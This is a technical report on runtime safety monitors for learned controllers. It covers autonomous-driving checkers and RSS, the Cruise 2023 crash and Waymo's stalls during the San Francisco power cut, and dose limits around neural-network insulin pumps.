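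That turn might have posed no risk of collision, in which case a monitor that checked only physics would have allowed it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured this weakness in a simulator. They gave a car faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area, in 108 runs for each type of monitor. The car completed its mission in about 44% of runs both with no monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and similar dangers. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission within the rules raised the share to 73%. It triggered the fallback 5.4 times per run, compared with 1.4 for the Simplex monitor.

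Nvidia's representatives describe a rejection in different ways. In Se's example, the classical stack vetoes the manoeuvre. According to Robohorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Nvidia's Sarah Tariq said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path from the two stacks, usually the learned model's. Both descriptions can be right if the classical stack replaces a rejected path with its own, which would make it both the monitor and the fallback controller. Nvidia would not need to build a third system, but if the classical stack failed to detect a parked lorry, it could approve a path into the lorry and offer a replacement that also hits it.

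Tariq's "usually" is the closest thing to an intervention rate in these accounts. Hawkins, in *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, reports the company's claim that drivers took over from its system about as often as from Tesla's in comparative tests. Quartz reports a similar claim from Wu. But both claims are about interventions by humans, and neither report gives a number. Se also noticed some hesitation and "ghost" braking for no apparent reason. These could have been needless interventions by the classical stack or faults in the learned model. Nvidia could presumably tell which from its logs.

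Nvidia's design is closer to Simplex than Waymo's appears to be. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told Wu during a test drive that the classical stack mattered because, with the learned model, "we don't know what it can't do". Sha made much the same argument in 2001. However, Sha's trusted component was simple, whereas a classical driving stack has to perceive the road, predict other traffic and plan a path. Nvidia's safety report describes driving software that uses more than 20 neural networks alongside conventional algorithms. If the CLA's classical stack includes such networks, it is partly learned, even though engineers divided up the work in the classical way.

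Maintaining a second complete driving system for runtime assurance is also expensive. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports Huang's estimate that the Mercedes project took several thousand people and at least five years. That estimate covers the whole product, so it doesn't show how much of the work went into the checker.

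Both stacks run on a single Orin chip, so one hardware fault could disable both the driver and the checker. That is tolerable while a human is watching the road. For Level 4, Nvidia plans to use two more powerful computers and additional sensors, including lidar, so the car can keep operating if one part fails. In S&P Global Mobility's *Q&A with NVIDIA*, Kani mentions tens of thousands of monitors within the software. He compares them to error correction in computer memory, which suggests they detect corrupted data rather than bad driving.

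Nvidia's published certificates are also easy to misread, because none of them proves that the learned model drives safely. Nvidia reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD found its operating system compliant with ISO 26262 at the strictest level, and that TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronics. On its product page, Nvidia calls the classical stack "safety-certified". It relies on testing to check the learned model. Wu put the number at five million simulated tests a day, up from the one million that Quartz had reported.

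### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Neither company's account gives the exact rule its monitor uses to judge whether a trajectory is safe. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, published such a rule in 2017. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, calls it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

A car in traffic has no recoverable state in the strict sense, because on a busy motorway with cars on every side, it cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it. RSS therefore assumes that other drivers stay within reasonable limits, and guarantees only that the car will never cause an accident. It expresses common-sense rules mathematically, such as not hitting another car from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is poor.

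The simplest case is one car following another in the same lane. If the rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u, the minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, and b is the least braking it will then apply. B is the hardest braking that the front car might use. The first three terms are the same as the takeover threshold for the car approaching an obstacle, with the response time in place of the check interval. The last term is the front car's own stopping distance, which the rear car can subtract because the front car cannot stop instantly.

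With the earlier figures of 20 m/s, 3 m/s² of acceleration, 5 m/s² of braking and a response time of 0.1 seconds, the first three terms come to 43.2 m. If the front car is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, so the safe gap is 18.2 m.

A slower monitor requires a larger safe gap. Wu said that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to turn sensor data into a decision, while Nvidia's learned model takes under 100. If a monitor took 0.3 seconds, the safe gap in this example would grow from 18.2 to 24.8 m.

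When the gap becomes unsafe, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A proof by induction shows that the rear car never hits the front car. Before any collision, the gap must first become unsafe, and the formula ensures that the proper response, started at that moment, prevents the collision. With several cars nearby, the monitor calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. These limits cannot conflict, because RSS never requires a car to speed up to escape one approaching from behind. The monitors in NASA's drone could make conflicting requests, so it needed a separate component to choose between them.

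Simplex needs small, precise rules like this one, which researchers have checked by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the RSS rules for distance along the road do not collide. The researchers then translated the model into Python code, preserving the proof, and compared the code's behaviour with a simulation.

The guarantee depends on the assumed limits. If the engineers assume the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the safe gap falls to 9.9 m, and a front car that brakes at 8 m/s² could cause a collision. If they assume the front car could stop instantly, the gap rises to 43.2 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider too large for normal traffic. They want regulators to set these values, because choosing each one means deciding how much risk other road users may impose.

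A more serious objection is that RSS takes the positions and speeds of other cars as given. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 15 m/s, the monitor accepts a gap of 18.2 m when the safe gap is 29.2 m. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the monitor has no distance to check.

Mobileye's answer to sensing errors is to detect every object with at least two independent systems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and argued that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. The arithmetic works if the systems are independent. If each makes no dangerous error in 100,000 hours, its error rate is below about 3 per 100,000 hours with 95% confidence. The chance that both fail in the same hour is then below 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just within the target. But if even 1% of one system's errors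 also affect the other, for example because of fog, the bound rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, 300 times the target. Other researchers have proposed versions of RSS that allow for uncertain perception. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites one called PURSS.

### Companies said to do without a checker

Tesla is the best-known company said to rely on a learned driver alone. Hawkins writes that it uses end-to-end neural networks exclusively. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work at Tesla, explained that "codifying human values was really difficult".

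That is also an objection to rule-based monitors. A driver stuck behind a double-parked van may cross a solid line to get past it, and most people would approve. A monitor that strictly enforced the line would leave the car stuck. Its engineers could add an exception for vans, then another for roadworks, but they would gradually rebuild the code that Tesla abandoned. A monitor that enforces only a few limits, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians, reduces this problem but misses more kinds of bad driving.

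Wayve, a British company, also promotes end-to-end learning. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that Wayve wants its AI to be the foundation model for "all of the best fleets and manufacturers around the world". According to the published interview, Wayve had to adopt carmakers' standards of reliability and work closely with their vehicles and infrastructure. A carmaker could therefore put its own checks around Wayve's model. Kani lists Wayve among the companies developing software for Nvidia's Level 4 hardware, and Wu says Nvidia's platform provides safety guardrails for other developers' models.

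An end-to-end driver can thus have a separate monitor, and neither Elluswamy's remark nor Kendall's rules one out. The claim that these companies have too few safeguards comes largely from Waymo. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Waymo has more relevant experience than its rivals, but Axios notes that Waymo would also benefit if regulators adopted its standards. The Axios article includes no test results that would let an outsider check the comparison.

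### What the crash rates show

The best safety evidence concerns Waymo's service as a whole. In a set of slides, Waymo compares more than 170 million driverless miles, up to December 2025, with how average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 82% to 83% fewer crashes that injured anyone or set off an airbag. Differences this large are unlikely to be due only to the choice of comparison, although the analysis is Waymo's own.

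These results are good evidence that the whole system is safer than a typical driver, but they can't show how much the validation layer contributes. Suppose the learned driver makes r mistakes per million miles that would cause a crash, the monitor and fallback prevent a share c of them, and unnecessary or badly timed interventions cause k new crashes. The number of crashes per million miles is then

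r(1 − c) + k.

If k is zero, a rate of one crash per million miles could come from a driver that makes one such mistake and a monitor that prevents nothing, or from a driver that makes 100 such mistakes and a monitor that prevents 99% of them. Removing the monitor would make no difference in the first case and multiply the crashes by 100 in the second. The total also includes crashes caused by other people and depends on the quality of Waymo's sensors and maps.

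A comparison with Tesla wouldn't show whether a monitor affects crash rates either. Hawkins reports that Tesla's driver-assistance system had covered more than 8.5 billion miles and been implicated in 23 injuries and at least two deaths. But human drivers supervised those miles, often on different roads, and Tesla's cars have no lidar.

Waymo probably has the data to answer the question. It could publish how many trajectories the layer rejects per million miles, then replay each case in the simulator without the layer to estimate how many rejections prevented a crash and how many were unnecessary. The results would depend on the simulator's accuracy, but they would be far more informative than another year of crash totals.

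Crash rates are also weak evidence about very rare events, for the same reason that flight tests are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that driverless cars have a thousand times fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, and Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that. They argued that simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because new software might confuse human drivers in ways the old software never did, and a simulator that was accurate for the old software might not include their reactions.

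### What the rules require

Car safety standards distinguish between a component that breaks and one that works as designed but makes a bad decision. ISO 26262 covers breakdowns and grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D. D is the strictest, whereas in aviation A is. According to Nvidia's safety report, a Level 2 car must detect a failure and return control to the driver, while a Level 4 car must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as a safe stop.

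ISO 26262 already allows for runtime assurance. Engineers may divide a safety requirement between two components if these are sufficiently independent. One can then carry the full requirement at ASIL D, the highest grade, while the other needs only ordinary quality management. A manufacturer can use this to justify pairing a learned driver that could not reach ASIL D with a conventional checker that does. The independence condition is demanding, however, and a checker that uses the learned driver's list of objects would have difficulty meeting it.

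The second problem falls under ISO 21448. A camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian may have no broken parts, so an ISO 26262 assessment could miss the danger. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer has to show that such failures are rare enough to leave no unreasonable risk. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it. IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions an automated car may make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It therefore addresses the weakness in RSS that Mobileye wanted regulators to resolve.

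These standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. United Nations regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when asked, and Regulation 171 covers driver assistance like the CLA's. The United States doesn't use the UN system, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Waymo wrote in 2025 that the industry had no consensus on how a company should show that an automated vehicle is ready for deployment.

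None of these standards or regulations requires a mathematical proof about a neural network, and no company appears to sell a car with a verified learned driver. Waymo says it aims for AI whose safety is "proven, not just promised", but its evidence is testing, the validation layer and its record on the road. A closed-loop proof would need a specification of safe city driving and a way to reason about every image the cameras might produce, and nobody has either. A company that wanted to sell proofs to carmakers would do better to start with the monitor, because a rule such as RSS is short enough to verify and ISO 26262 gives carmakers a reason to pay for the proof.

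## When the fallback fails: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

A driverless car's usual last resort is to stop, either where it is or at the roadside. The industry calls the result a minimal-risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped car and a lower risk of a crash. Despite the name, he notes, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along the road while pulling over. In 2025 Waymo cars that had stopped and were waiting for instructions held up an ambulance and fire crews in San Francisco.

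### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm a pedestrian in central San Francisco walked into a crossing against the signal and paused in front of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent used the Cruise car's data to reconstruct what followed, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

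| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer away |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers another stop |
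| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane, though a human driver probably could not have reacted in time. The car's later movement is harder to excuse, since Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

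The car moved because its software misjudged which part of it had been hit. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the car would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, the side of the impact and the apparent severity. The software worked out the side from the object's last tracked position. The lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane, so the software recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact it was meant to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop.

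Recognising her as a person would not have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The software also had no broken parts to detect, since Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure, which occurs without a malfunction.

A much cruder check on the car's wheels ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others, and the car entered a fault mode that stopped it. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The wheel check was more dependable here than the software that had chosen the manoeuvre because it didn't need to estimate where she was. But it triggered only after four seconds of dragging, and the car took another three seconds to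 stop.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. He suggests that the designers may have wanted to clear the lane quickly because stalled Cruise cars had drawn public criticism for blocking traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless fleet. In November it recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and said the updated software would have kept the car still. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The company eventually ceased operations.

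These losses are a poor measure of the damage a bad fallback does, because Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff did not point it out to the DMV but relied on a video, which officials may not have seen properly because of a poor internet connection. Koopman says this failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down operations.

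### A sound rule and a false picture

Cruise's rule was reasonable for a side impact, since a car with a dented door should usually get out of traffic. On 2 October, the software classified the collision as a side impact, but a woman was under the car. A proof that takes perception as given shows only that the fallback's action is safe in the state the software estimates. Cruise could therefore have had a valid proof of its pull-over manoeuvre, and the car would still have dragged her.

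A stronger rule would require the action to be safe in every state consistent with the evidence. The car had detected a collision with something that might be a person, and had then lost track of it. A person might have been underneath, so the car should have stayed still. Koopman recommends much the same rule, that a car should not move until the location of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who may be under the car. Engineers could prove that a fallback obeys this rule without assuming that its perception is always right, as long as the software reliably registers its own uncertainty.

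The drawback is that more cars would stand in traffic after minor bumps. Suppose that moving a car with someone underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as leaving a car in the lane. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 1,000. If the car is blocking a fire engine, the acceptable chance is higher. Somebody has to decide these values before the fallback can be verified.

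Road testing was unlikely to expose the problem. Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only a little over five million in total. A fault of that frequency would be expected to appear two to 20 times in the 200 million miles that Waymo has driven.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut of December 2025

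On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and it waits until it gets an answer.

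Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Answers took longer, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

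It is unclear how many cars stalled. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this confuses stops with cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and some may have been ordinary traffic delays. The SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand is a better indication of the serious cases.

Waymo does not mention its validation layer in its explanation, but the confirmation request works like a monitor with a latched fallback. When the software's confidence is too low, the car stands still until a human releases it. This is a cautious design for a small fleet. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations during its early deployment and found them effective in smaller outages.

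Many cars share the same remote staff. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If requests rise by a third, to 24 a minute, the backlog grows by four a minute. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting and blocking the road, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. The backlog levels off only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to send new requests.

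Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the company's fleet at more than 2,500 cars. That is about 36 cars for each assistant, even if all 70 were on duty. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of cars to assistants.

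### Effects on the city

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third stood in the way at the substation where the power cut began. Stopped cars also blocked public transport in seven of the incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

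The agency warns that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. The times it recorded show that problems also occurred outside the peak in requests. Firefighters encountered the car at the substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge that Waymo describes. Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new rides did not move the cars that were already stuck.

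Some cars also blocked one another. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The simulated robots under Black-Box Simplex had a related problem until their monitor could intervene on a few of them at a time.

Every car in a fleet could obey a rule such as "do not enter a dark junction without confirmation" while together they blocked a street to ambulances. Preventing this requires a specification for the whole fleet, for example that an emergency vehicle can always get through. Proving each car safe separately does not prove that the fleet meets that specification.

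### What Waymo changed

Waymo now marks regions that have lost power, so its cars have more context at dark signals and send fewer requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests. At the March hearing, the company apologised and said it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

The changes address dark traffic signals well but other causes of mass stoppages less directly. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency workers had not worked as designed. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November Waymo paused its San Francisco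 service again because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Removing one trigger at a time helps, but the fleet may still stop when it meets an unfamiliar one.

### Whether a verified controller would have done better

A defender of runtime assurance can reply that these were flaws of sensing and specification, which a verified learned controller would have shared. This is largely right for Cruise. A closed-loop proof about the car's driving would also have relied on the pedestrian's estimated position, so it would have been just as wrong about the side of the impact.

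The crash still weakens the economic case for runtime assurance, because deciding when to use the fallback may be harder than ordinary driving. Pulling over looks like the kind of simple fallback that Sha had in mind, but deciding whether to do it after the collision meant locating a person whom the car's sensors could barely detect. ASTM F3269, if it applied to cars, would have required assured data for that decision, and a track of the person that kept dropping out would hardly have qualified. Trying to verify the fallback might have helped, because the engineers would have had to write down their assumption that the software would always correctly identify where an impact occurred, and someone could have challenged it before the crash.

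The reply is less convincing for Waymo. Its cars stopped because the company did not trust the learned driver to handle every dark junction without human confirmation. If Waymo had a proof that the driver crossed such junctions safely, it could have dropped the confirmations, and the backlog would not have formed. However, sending the cars information about the power cut was much easier than producing that proof, which would need a specification of how human drivers behave when the lights fail, as well as reliable perception of cross traffic.

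A verified driver would also need a fallback for when the assumptions behind its proof no longer held. A flood or an earthquake could invalidate them for every car in the city at once, and if each car stopped, the streets would fill up as they did in December. An earthquake could also cut the radio link to the remote staff. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and Koopman told Reuters that regulators should demand some sort of proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Most of that evidence would have to concern staffing, communications and how the cars clear a road together, whether or not the neural network was verified.

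## Insulin pumps: a neural network in a regulated medical device

An insulin pump has a simpler fallback than a robotaxi because stopping it affects only its user, whereas a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. However, a pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered, which may keep lowering the user's blood glucose for hours, so a monitor often has to act before the glucose readings show any danger.

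### Sensor, algorithm and pump

In type 1 diabetes, the body stops making insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood and into the tissues. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8.4 million people have the condition. An automated insulin delivery system handles part of the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. A dosing algorithm calculates how much insulin the user needs, and a pump delivers it. Most commercial systems still rely on the user to announce meals, according to the review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*.

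Too much insulin lowers blood glucose, which can cause seizures and unconsciousness and can kill within hours. Too little lets glucose rise, which can kill within days and damages blood vessels over the long term. The American Diabetes Association recommends keeping blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) at least 70% of the time, and below 70 less than 4% of the time.

Injected insulin also works slowly. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* reports absorption delays of 30 to 100 minutes, and a dose can take up to six hours to act fully. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* explains that researchers came to prefer model-predictive control partly because it forecasts glucose and can allow for these delays.

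### Limits in approved pumps

Approved pumps contain simple rules that reduce or stop insulin. Basal-IQ, an early system from Tandem Diabetes Care, stops delivery if glucose is below 70 mg/dL or likely to fall below 80 within 30 minutes. Delivery resumes when glucose starts to rise, or after 120 minutes of suspension within a 150-minute window, according to the pump's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator. Tandem's later system, Control-IQ, reduces background insulin when it predicts a value below 112.5 mg/dL and stops it below 70 (Business Wire, 2020).

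Other manufacturers use similar rules. Medtronic's software suspends insulin for 30 minutes to two hours, according to an FDA summary on Innolitics's website. The Omnipod 5 caps delivery at a preset background rate after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to another summary on the same site.

This fallback needs time limits because a pump can safely stop for only a few hours. A Waymo car at a dark junction can wait indefinitely for a human, but a pump that waited all night for its sleeping user to restart it could cause dangerously high glucose.

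These rules are sometimes part of the dosing algorithm, whereas a monitor in a Simplex system would be separate from it. A patent granted in 2021, *Method and system for the safety, analysis and supervision of insulin pump*, describes a design closer to Simplex, in which a supervisor between the request for insulin and its delivery intercepts excessive doses.

### What the FDA requires

In December 2019, at Tandem's request, the FDA created a category for dosing software that commands a separate pump. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) put such software in Class II, below the class that needs full premarket approval. Later manufacturers can get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

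The manufacturer must provide clinical data that represent the intended users, and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely. The manufacturer must also trace every hazard to a control that it has validated in the final design. The software must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump, handle data outside the expected range, and log its commands and malfunctions. The software may normally use only sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, a rule similar to the ASTM F3269 requirement for assured data.

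The rule does not require a formal proof or a separate monitor, and it does not distinguish between learned and hand-written algorithms. A company could therefore seek clearance for a neural network based on clinical trials. Trials measure average glucose control well but detect rare overdoses poorly. If 100 people used a pump for six months without a severe low, the true rate could still be as high as about six per 100 people a year, at 95% confidence. The FDA can demand further data on rare events after a product goes on sale.

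No approved pump appears to use a neural network to set doses, and Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none did. The FDA continues to clear products under the rule. It cleared Medtronic's suspension software in February 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026) and Tandem's latest dosing software in April (Innolitics, *Control-IQ+ technology*, 2026).

### Why stopping the pump is a slow fallback

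A simple model shows how little a pump can do once a fall has begun. Suppose a user needs one unit of insulin an hour to keep glucose steady, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, acting evenly over six hours. If the pump stops, the insulin already in the body keeps working. After t hours, glucose is higher than it would otherwise have been by only

50t²/12 mg/dL.

That is about 1 mg/dL after half an hour, 4 after an hour and 17 after two hours. Real insulin acts less evenly, so these figures are rough. But they suggest that a monitor that predicts 30 minutes ahead can do little to prevent the low it predicts, and mainly makes it shallower and shorter.

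*Design of a Modular Safety System for the Artificial Pancreas* describes a trial participant who had taken about three units too much insulin before arriving at the clinic. The controller reduced her insulin, and she took four carbohydrate supplements after alerts from the safety system. Her glucose still went too low, but staff could manage it.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on both the glucose reading and the insulin still active in the body. The quickest remedy for low glucose is to eat sugar, which the pump can't do for the user. Some experimental systems also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so their fallback can counteract an overdose. With an insulin-only pump, the monitor has to limit doses before delivery.

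### The University of Virginia trial

Boris Kovatchev's team at the University of Virginia ran what it called the first clinical trial of an artificial pancreas controlled by a neural network, and published the results in 2024. The network copied the university's model-predictive algorithm. The team trained it on about 4.5 million simulated days of that algorithm's operation, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026).

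Fifteen adults who already used Control-IQ took part. The University of Virginia's registry entry, *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, describes a randomised crossover design, in which each person tried both algorithms in random order. Each session took place in a supervised hotel and lasted 20 hours, including an 18-hour experiment. The team kept meals and activities the same.

| Measure | Neural network | Original algorithm |
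|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Mean glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in time in range was 0.63 percentage points. Kovatchev called the results identical in *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, but that is too strong, because the trial was too small to test formally whether the network was no worse. Running both algorithms on the same inputs gives better evidence. Their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, or at most about 0.6 units in total over 18 hours, though a small average doesn't rule out a rare large error.

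The simpler calculation can run on a cheap chip inside the pump, much as the ACAS Xu networks saved memory on drones. The pump does not need the seven milliseconds saved, because it calculates a dose only every few minutes. Kovatchev's longer-term aim is a network that learns from its user, which this one did not do during the trial. Once a network departs from the original algorithm, engineers can no longer judge it by how well it copies that algorithm.

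It is unclear whether separate software limited the network's doses. Neither the registry entry nor the University of Virginia's announcement, *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), mentions such limits. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the researchers themselves stressed that neural networks need external safety supervision.

### Later trials of learned dosing

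*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a home trial of a later version, which six adults used for a week with remote safety monitoring. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the network took up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500 for the previous version. Without meal announcements, participants spent 67.7% of their time in range and about 1.6% below 70 mg/dL. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. At one dose every five minutes, the other 1% would be about three doses a day, and a safety engineer would want to know how much those differed from the original's.

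Learned components can also cause the kind of error that a monitor has to prevent, such as an overdose of insulin for a meal that nobody ate. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects meals and delivers insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes, but about one in six of its detections was false.

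Two other trials in the review included safety layers. One used a neural network as the monitor instead of the controller. The network predicted low glucose and suspended a conventional controller. Both systems in that trial had the same monitor, so the results don't show how much it helped. In the other trial, a learned adviser called PEPPER recommended meal doses, and safety limits constrained a median of 5% of those doses. Across all seven trials, the AI systems caused no increase in severe lows, but most of the trials were small or short.

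### Limits around an untrusted network

Venugopalan and colleagues built their system, GlucOS, to keep users safe even if the neural network is malicious. The network predicts what the body will need and proposes a dose, while a simple conventional controller calculates another dose from current readings. The software compares their totals over the past three hours and lets the network exceed the conventional controller's total by no more than three hours' worth of background insulin. The researchers reason that all correct algorithms deliver the same total over a long enough period, so a good network should differ mainly in timing.

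In the simple model above, the network could deliver three units at once for an expected meal. If the user didn't eat, the pump would then withhold insulin for three hours, but glucose would still fall by about 38 mg/dL. A user who started at 120 mg/dL would stay in range, but one who started at 100 would drop to about 62. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction could cause low glucose and claim only to limit the effect.

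They tested the limits on 21 virtual patients in an FDA-approved simulator. When they multiplied the network's doses by ten, every patient spent the whole time below 70 mg/dL, which would probably have been fatal. With the limits in place, the patients spent an average of 78.22% of their time in range despite the same attack. The limits also affected a network that worked properly:

| Time in range | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
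|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | 88.25% | 81.98% | 77.31% |
| Network alone | 93.49% | 85.23% | 86.6% |
| Network with limits | 92.88% | 82.38% | 85.42% |

Adults and children kept nearly nine-tenths of the network's advantage over the simple controller, but adolescents kept only about an eighth. A single limit may therefore suit some groups much better than others. The system has had little use outside the simulator. One person had used the full system since November 2023, and six others had used only its alerts.

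### Proofs about insulin and other drugs

The GlucOS team proved parts of the dosing and safety software correct, but not the neural network. They translated the code into Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof tools, and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were sound; the bugs were in parts that had seemed less important, such as user settings. The team then copied the corrected code back by hand, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the app that runs on the phone.

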